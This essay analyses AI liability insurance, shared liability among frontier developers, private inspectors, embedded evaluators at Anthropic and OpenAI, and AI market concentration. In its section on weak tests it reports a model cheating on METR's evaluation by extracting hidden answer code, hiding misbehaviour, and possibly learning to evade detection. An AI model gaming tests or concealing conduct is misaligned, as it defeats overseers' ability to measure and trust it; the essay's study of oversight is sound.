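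Developers know much more about their own models than insurers do. This leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of all developers have a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss and the other half have a 2% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each developer $12.5 million to break even. The safer developers expect to lose only $5 million, so many of them leave, and the insurer has to raise its price towards $20 million. A legal requirement to buy insurance would keep the safer developers in the market, but they would be subsidising the riskier ones.

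Cyber insurers have made some progress on a similar problem. They used to rely on long yearly questionnaires, but many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. An AI insurer could likewise test a customer's model for weaknesses by attacking it, or hire an outside inspector to do so.

If none of this works, the insurer can still base premiums on things that are easy to measure, such as a company's size and how widely people use its model. Trout argues that even crude premiums would slow a reckless race, because expanding would cost more. But the premium wouldn't fall if a developer tested its model for another month. Crude pricing can therefore reduce the amount of risky activity, but it does little to make each release safer.

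### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, many companies had some AI insurance without asking for it, because their general policies didn't mention AI and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they began to remove it as AI-related losses grew. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

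Erin Kenneally argues in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, also says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, insurers can't simply reuse the conditions that worked for cyber insurance.

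In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes government measures to build up the AI insurance market. Slower adoption isn't always a loss, though. A hospital that knows its insurance excludes AI mistakes has good reason to check the AI's output. Such exclusions do more harm when the operator can't afford to compensate its victims.

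Several start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, have begun to help price AI risk or sell dedicated cover. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). The monitoring would largely solve the insurer's problem of seeing what the customer does. But the $10 million Harbor raised could back only small claims, and blocking an operator's agents would not prevent an accident inside a frontier developer's laboratory.

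Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss far smaller than the catastrophes in this debate.

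Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few of them might cover a developer for catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. Probably no insurer would sell cover much above $500 million. Ordinary insurance against a technology company's errors costs 0.3–3% of the limit. At 10%, a developer would pay $50 million a year for $500 million of cover. If the true yearly chance of a full payout were 1%, expected claims would account for only $5 million of that, and the rest would mostly reflect the insurer's uncertainty.

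Trout would therefore require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. The developers couldn't use a captive, which is an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A captive moves money within the same company and has little power to refuse its parent. In Trout's view, a broader rule with limits of about $100 million would add little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and learn about the other risks only as claims came in.

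No insurer is likely to sell $2 billion of cover, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer's premiums would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so each would have a reason to care how its rivals behave. If the developers refuse to form one, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

### Making rivals pay the rest

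*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes creating that reason by law. If a court finds a developer liable for a catastrophe in the usual way, that developer pays until it has nothing left or reaches another threshold set by law. The other frontier developers then have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is. A formula would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

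Suppose developer A has a 1% chance each year of causing a $300 billion catastrophe. A is worth $50 billion, so its rivals B and C would owe the remaining $250 billion. The formula assigns 40% of that to B and 60% to C. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve A's risk.

| Developer | Worth | Payment if A causes the catastrophe | Expected cost per year | Yearly saving from A's precaution |
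|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| B | $200 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| C | $400 billion | $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |

The precaution would save $1.5 billion a year in expected harm, so a social planner would take it. A would save only $0.25 billion, so it would not take the precaution alone. Under ordinary liability, B and C owe nothing for A's accidents and have no financial reason to look into A's safety. Under Friedman's rule, they would save $1.25 billion between them, so they could pay for the whole precaution and still save money. They would also want to know whether A was taking the precaution.

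But neither B nor C would pay the full $1 billion alone, so they need an agreement. With ten developers instead of three, each would have less to gain from watching A and more reason to leave it to others. The rule works best in an industry with few companies, such as frontier AI today.

Developers that meet to discuss safety could also collude to raise prices or delay products. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the rule of reason, the antitrust test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but suggests adding an explicit exemption to be sure. It would have been hard to win support for that exemption in September 2026, when the administration and Senator Hawley were attacking Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. According to Trout, the legal risk is lower for a mutual because federal law already shields insurers from much of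 antitrust law.

The rule also makes careful companies pay for careless ones. Friedman answers that safer companies would pay smaller shares, but the formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size. If C doubled its spending on testing, its share would still be 60%. To reward care, the formula would have to include something like inspection results, and the developers would then dispute who should do the inspecting.

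New companies might also stay out of the market. A start-up worth $1 billion with a 2% share of A's shortfall would owe $5 billion and go bankrupt because of someone else's accident. Its investors might refuse to take that chance. Or they might ignore it, since they can't lose more than they invested. The rule would then give the start-up little reason to monitor anyone. Established rivals could also demand safety practices that only a large company can afford. Basing shares on company size helps limit what start-ups owe, and Trout suggests that small developers' required insurance could rise with their activity. A mutual also couldn't arbitrarily shut companies out, because its protection from antitrust law doesn't cover boycotts.

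Friedman argues that moral hazard would stay small if a developer had to spend everything it owned before its rivals paid, because A would lose its $50 billion with or without the rule. But A's bankruptcy could be harmful if A were close to an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous company bought its assets. Friedman therefore considers a lower threshold, perhaps requiring A to repay its rivals later. If A paid only the first $20 billion and never repaid the rest, the precaution would save it $0.1 billion a year instead of $0.25 billion.

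Friedman's model for the rule is the American system of insurance guaranty associations, in which solvent insurers pay the claims against a failed one. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith tested in 1997 whether guaranty funds made insurers monitor each other, and found instead that shareholder-owned insurers took more risk with their investments after states set the funds up. But there are hundreds of insurers, so each has little to gain from watching a rival, and three or four AI developers might behave differently.

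### The nuclear pool and the vaccine fund

American nuclear plants have shared some liability for accidents for decades. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry owes the public after an accident and requires funding to be arranged in advance. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool pay equal shares of up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Together, the insurance and these payments provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge.

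Owners can spread the second payment over time, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of the worst accidents could wait more than six years for all the money. This hasn't mattered so far because no accident has used up the first tier. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million.

The first tier is cheap. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025 for its $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit. The rate that insurers mentioned to Trout for AI catastrophes is about 30 to 45 times as high. Nuclear insurers have decades of records and cover a few types of plant, and a government regulator licenses every reactor.

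Unlike in Friedman's proposal, the other owners start paying once the insurance runs out, even if the owner responsible still has plenty of money. Owners also owe the same amount for each reactor, however safe it is. The payments therefore give owners little reason to be careful, but they also stand to lose a reactor that may be worth billions if it melts down. An AI developer doesn't face a similar loss if its agents wreck a hospital's computers, because it still has its model.

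The nuclear case also suggests that shared liability doesn't lead to monitoring by itself. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but reactor owners set up an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island. This may be partly because the payments were small, at up to $5 million per reactor. Five AI developers would each have to risk about $3 billion to match the nuclear pool, which would give them a stronger reason to start monitoring each other early.

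The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that critics see the cap as a subsidy that hides part of the cost of nuclear power, while supporters value a source of compensation that is certain and fairly quick. Both are right, and a cap on AI liability would involve the same trade-off. It would make insurance easier to sell, but it would also stop developers from caring about any loss above the limit.

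Another model is no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries, one of several precedents for AI that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers. Congress created the main American programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven vaccine makers out of the market. People who suffer certain injuries soon after a routine vaccination can claim from a federal fund without proving that anyone was careless. They must try the fund before they sue the maker. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

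The tax is the same for a safe vaccine as for a less safe one, so it gives makers no reason to make their vaccines safer. That is tolerable because the Food and Drug Administration tests vaccines before anyone can sell them. Trout makes the same point about the federal oil spill fund, arguing that a fund financed by a fixed tax per barrel makes sense only alongside strict regulation. The United States has no comparable approval process for AI models, so a flat tax on AI use would compensate victims without changing developers' incentives.

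Officials running a vaccine fund also need to know which injuries vaccines cause. They keep a list, and a patient whose injury is on it usually doesn't have to prove the cause. Nobody could yet write such a list for AI, except perhaps for harms from narrow uses, such as wrong drug doses. Tran also questions the use of public money. Vaccination protects people who were never vaccinated, which helps justify public support, but many uses of AI don't benefit outsiders in this way.

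### Losses above every cap

Each of these schemes limits how much it pays. The vaccine fund pays at most $250,000 for a death, and a family that accepts the money bears the rest of its loss. The nuclear pool pays at most about $16.3 billion for each accident, while the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American disaster would be $47.8 billion, about half of that damage. Congress would then decide whether to pay more, and the law doesn't name a source for the money.

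Friedman's rule has no fixed cap, but the developers can't pay more than they own. A, B and C are worth $650 billion together, so a $1 trillion catastrophe would leave at least $350 billion unpaid. If the disaster also halved the value of all three companies, $675 billion would go unpaid. Victims would bear that loss unless taxpayers covered it.

Taxpayers often step in when losses are larger than companies can pay. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it, and the government eventually supported the market at subsidised rates. An AI developer that expects a similar rescue has free insurance from the public, which creates moral hazard.

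Trout suggests that the government could instead charge developers in advance for the losses that private insurers won't cover. If the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe were 1% a year, the fair charge for the $350 billion gap would be $3.5 billion a year, and if it were 0.1%, $350 million. The government would have to estimate that chance with no more loss records than the insurers have.

This charge would work as a Pigouvian tax. Unlike damages, it could cover even human extinction, because developers would pay it before the catastrophe happened. The government could spend the money on making the catastrophe less likely.

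## Private inspectors for AI companies

Several proposals would make private inspectors the main overseers of frontier developers, because governments lack the staff and speed to do the job themselves. But most private inspectors risk much less than an insurer, which has to pay the claims that follow if it inspects a customer badly. Accountants and food-safety auditors collect a fee from the company they inspect, and someone else usually bears the loss if they miss a problem.

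### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, sets out the best-known plan. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulator would choose its method, which might involve monitoring hardware, risk-assessment software or a complaints procedure, and the government would check whether the regulators achieve the outcome.

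The claimed advantages are speed and expertise. A legislature can take years to agree on a technical standard, while a private regulator can change its tests the week a new model appears. It can also pay engineers what AI companies pay them, and it can win customers by inventing cheaper methods. Hadfield and Clark's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that private regulators could adapt their services to countries that want different outcomes, without worldwide coordination. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called for a market in AI testing companies in 2024.

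The plan works best when the government can observe the outcome. Self-driving cars crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's customers with another's, but catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% a year under good oversight and 2% under lenient oversight. Three developers would then have a 74% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years under a good regulator, and a 55% chance under a lenient one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of which kind of regulator the government had licensed.

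### Why inspectors go easy on their clients

In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the same goal for public protection for every private regulator, so regulators aren't meant to compete on it. But a developer that pays for its own oversight has a reason to choose a lenient regulator. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm to other people. A strict regulator that charges $5 million and requires the test would cost the developer $15 million. A lenient one that charges the same fee and skips the test would cost only $5 million. Even if the strict regulator charged nothing, the developer would save $5 million by choosing the lenient one.

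The government can respond by threatening to take away licences. The developer gains $10 million from leniency, so it could pass up to that amount to the regulator through higher fees or other work. If a licence is worth $50 million in future profits, the regulator has a financial reason to stay strict only when the chance of losing the licence for leniency is above 20%. If price competition cuts the value of the licence to $20 million, that chance has to be above 50%.

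Private regulators also have very few possible clients in frontier AI. A regulator with three clients of similar size loses a third of its income if one of them leaves.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

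Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, but some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

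The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the audit system for those plants in several ways at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

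The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could measure honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. So the reform changed auditors' behavior rather than merely replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

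A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants in the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of punishment, because Gujarat's regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

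The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if no one repeated the readings, and auditors could still attract customers by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, while the researchers estimate that doing the work honestly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it.

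The results come from small and medium-sized plants in one state, and the auditors knew that the scheme might end after two years. The results are still much stronger evidence than anything available on AI inspectors, and they suggest that licences and rotation aren't enough if the inspected company keeps choosing and paying the inspector.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the largest agencies sell those grades to the borrowers themselves. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their top grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, then downgraded them sharply when homeowners stopped paying.

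Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect such errors to payment. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold in slices. The team that monitored the ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

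The rating agencies had long histories and valuable reputations, but these did not protect investors. This is a reason to doubt that an AI inspector will stay honest just to protect its name. Besides the problem with how they were paid, the agencies relied on models that underestimated how many mortgages would default at the same time, so even an honest analyst using those models would have been too optimistic.

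In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. A borrower could still choose which agency to hire.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for a certificate

Hadfield and Clark would make oversight compulsory. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. A developer that opted in would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer. It could still sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

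The system resembles negligence, except that a private body sets the standard of care in advance. The developer knows what it has to do, and no court has to decide how a careful company trains a frontier model. But the hospital gets no compensation for the harm that remains, and the developer loses a reason to do more than the certificate requires. In the earlier example, $5 million of research would have prevented $10 million of expected harm, but a certified developer would save nothing by funding the research if the harm came from misuse. And if the certifier's standard were too low, a court could no longer correct for this by making the developer pay.

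The protection would also make a lenient certifier more valuable. A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in misuse claims would pay up to that much for a certificate, and it would prefer the certifier that demanded the least. Start-ups with too little money to pay damages would have little reason to seek a certificate, so the scheme would appeal most to the companies that lawsuits already deter.

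Another drawback, according to an essay in The Dispatch, is that companies will opt in only if liability remains a serious threat, so making liability law fairer or simpler could weaken the scheme. The essay also warns that officials who leave oversight to private bodies will lose touch with the technology. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's proposal too, since a government that can't judge an AI model will struggle to judge the people who inspect it. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general approach but sees limits to it for transformative AI and for AI that governments treat as a security matter. In the security case, a government customer might care very little about a certificate.

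### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require private inspection of the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still pending in committee.

The inspection rule covers developers that, over the past three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", or verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would examine how the developer manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. It would see unredacted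 records and also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

To pass, a developer must reduce a model's expected harm below its expected benefits. This is looser than a social planner's standard. A model with $100 billion of expected benefits and $60 billion of expected harm would pass, even if a $2 billion precaution could halve the harm. The test also requires verifiers to estimate a model's benefits, which has little to do with finding its dangers.

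The developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, since the bill provides no other source of money. The bill forbids any payment that depends on the result of a separate yearly audit, which checks whether developers follow their own safety plans. It doesn't repeat this ban for verifiers, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding. Even a fixed fee wouldn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one.

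The bill includes some safeguards that Gujarat's old system lacked or rarely used. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad one. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment at any time to check the findings. This could work like the repeat readings in Gujarat, but only if officials used the power often and chose a different verifier for the second assessment. Verifiers also have a good reason to put problems in writing, because a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

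A model can stay on the market after failing a review. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will make the recommended fixes, and the verifier has a week to judge whether the plan is adequate. Developers that refuse access, don't respond or don't publish the report can owe up to $1 million a day. That is about a fifth of revenue for the smallest company covered, but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales. The bill sets no specific fine for failing to make a recommended fix, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when fixes are mandatory.

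If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million a day.

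According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, audits and incident reports, such as those in California's SB 53. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which suggests that victims could still sue developers. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

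Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But a verifier immune from most lawsuits would risk little except losing its licence or its customers. Fathom's article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal for governing frontier AI so far, because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law. Ball's 2025 paper lists fellowships at both organisations, so this support comes from a fairly small circle. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to an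 earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime", as one critic called it.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have also begun to let inspectors in voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

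In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

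Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail. They can be compared with the other systems:

| System | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who repeats the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
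| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | Another verifier, if the Under Secretary orders it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Nobody, under the published terms |

Transluce is working without a fee, which removes the most obvious reason for leniency, but it can't do its work without access from OpenAI. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more information. The two organisations intend to hold a larger assessment in 2027 but haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position might soften a report to get invited back. Transluce has some protection, because it will publish which requests OpenAI refused and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

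Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. With this funding, METR can risk upsetting a developer, provided its donors have no stake in the result. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI seems less secure. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

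One case suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on AI's role in research. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. However, a developer under less public scrutiny might have chosen a friendlier reviewer.

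The right to publish is also limited. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face break-in showed how dangerous a model can be before release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

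METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove from an inspector's report even without a veto. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the important evidence that was missing. But outsiders can't check how well the removed evidence supports the conclusions, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

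Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that inspection is meant to make safer. The FRONTIER Act offers a better compromise. Developers could remove trade secrets from the public version, but the Under Secretary would receive the full report and could review redactions that seemed too broad. At OpenAI, Transluce's full report will go to the foundation's safety committee, which is independent of the company's managers but not a public authority.

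### When the tests are weak

In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same instruments and find out whether the first had lied. AI inspectors often lack a reliable instrument. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400, if it left out the attempts that involved cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

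No payment scheme would have narrowed that range. Suppose 100 models are dangerous. An honest inspector whose test catches 40% of them would pass the other 60. A dishonest inspector whose test catches 90% could hide half of what it found and still pass only 55. If the second inspector were honest, it would pass only 10. Better incentives are therefore worth much more once good tests exist.

An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could do harm if applied too early. If two inspectors use the same weak test, they will agree and both earn the bonus. An inspector who tried a better test and found something new would look inaccurate.

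Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before the model was finished, so testing only the finished model could not have caught it. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. These are good reasons to put inspectors inside companies. However, according to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

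Inspectors could find less misbehaviour even if models haven't become safer. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse conduct. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model had become safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour, inspectors would need to study how the developer trained and monitored it, and use tests that the model couldn't recognise as tests.

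## When a few companies supply the most capable models

Inspectors of frontier AI have few possible clients because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A developer pays for training before its first sale, and pays the same amount whether ten million people use the model or a billion. Suppose it spends $5 billion a year on training, and each user then costs it $60 a year in computing:

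| Users | Training cost per user | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $500 | $560 |
| 50 million | $100 | $160 |
| 200 million | $25 | $85 |
| 1 billion | $5 | $65 |

A newcomer with 10 million users can't match the price of a company with a billion, even if its model is just as good.

The size of the market limits how many developers can survive. If 200 million people each pay $150 a year and cost $60 a year to serve, they bring in $18 billion after serving costs, enough to cover training for three developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years. If training costs triple and the market doesn't grow, there is room for only one developer. If the market triples as well, there is still room for three. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether training costs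 or the market will grow faster, and nobody else seems to know.

The other inputs are also scarce. In 2023 Nvidia sold about 90% of the graphics processors used for AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. Skilled researchers prefer to work at companies that have the chips, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Data from users helps a developer improve its model, although this advantage fades if each extra batch of data improves the model less than the one before.

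Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that search engines and social networks never had. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could pull further ahead each year until nobody else can compete.

### Competition in 2026

So far the leading companies have not pulled far ahead of their rivals. When Korinek and Vipra first wrote about the market in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly the best model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced a better model than the original GPT-4.

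The OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers of these models rose from 9 to 47. Eight of them offered the best quality available at some price, compared with only two developers three years earlier, and a model usually remained the best at its price for only a few months.

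Market shares are harder to find, as the OECD admits. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had an estimated 69% of spending on generative AI. The two estimates cover different markets, but they suggest that the market leader has changed and that a few companies still receive most of the money.

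Open-weight models limit how much companies can charge for closed models. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If customers can run a slightly older open-weight model for $60, a company that charges $150 has to convince them that its model is worth the extra $90.

But open weights don't necessarily lead to more frontier developers. If a developer earns $90 a year per user above running costs, it needs about 56 million users to recover $5 billion in a year. If free imitations catch up after six months, it has half as long to recover the money and needs about 111 million users. Imitation lowers prices for customers, but it can also mean fewer companies at the frontier.

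Low prices today don't guarantee low prices later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or two survivors started to earn monopoly profits. A lower price per token (the unit of text that developers charge for) also doesn't always make a task cheaper. If the price falls by 80% but an AI agent uses ten times as many tokens for a task, the task costs twice as much.

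High market shares don't prove market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a company may have a large share because it is more efficient. The better test is whether customers could switch to a rival if the company raised its price.

### Double harm in a country that imports AI

If one company did win the market, the countries that buy its AI could lose much of the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Workers there lose when cheap AI replaces them and lose again when the monopolist raises its price, a combination the paper calls "double harm".

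The country has two sectors. One provides ordinary services, such as care, and employs both skilled and unskilled workers. The other consists of many firms with slightly different products, and AI can replace all of its unskilled workers. Those workers then look for jobs in services, where crowding pushes down their wages.

The monopolist charges a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee, φ, for each firm. The number of firms that can survive in the AI sector is

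N = αY/[σ(F + φ)],

where Y is national income, α is the share of income that people spend on the sector, F is a fixed fee that each firm pays at home, and σ measures how easily customers switch between firms. A higher access fee means fewer firms and less choice. With the price of services held at 1, the country's real income with AI, relative to its real income without AI, is

(m₀/m₁)^α × (N₁/N₀)^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀),

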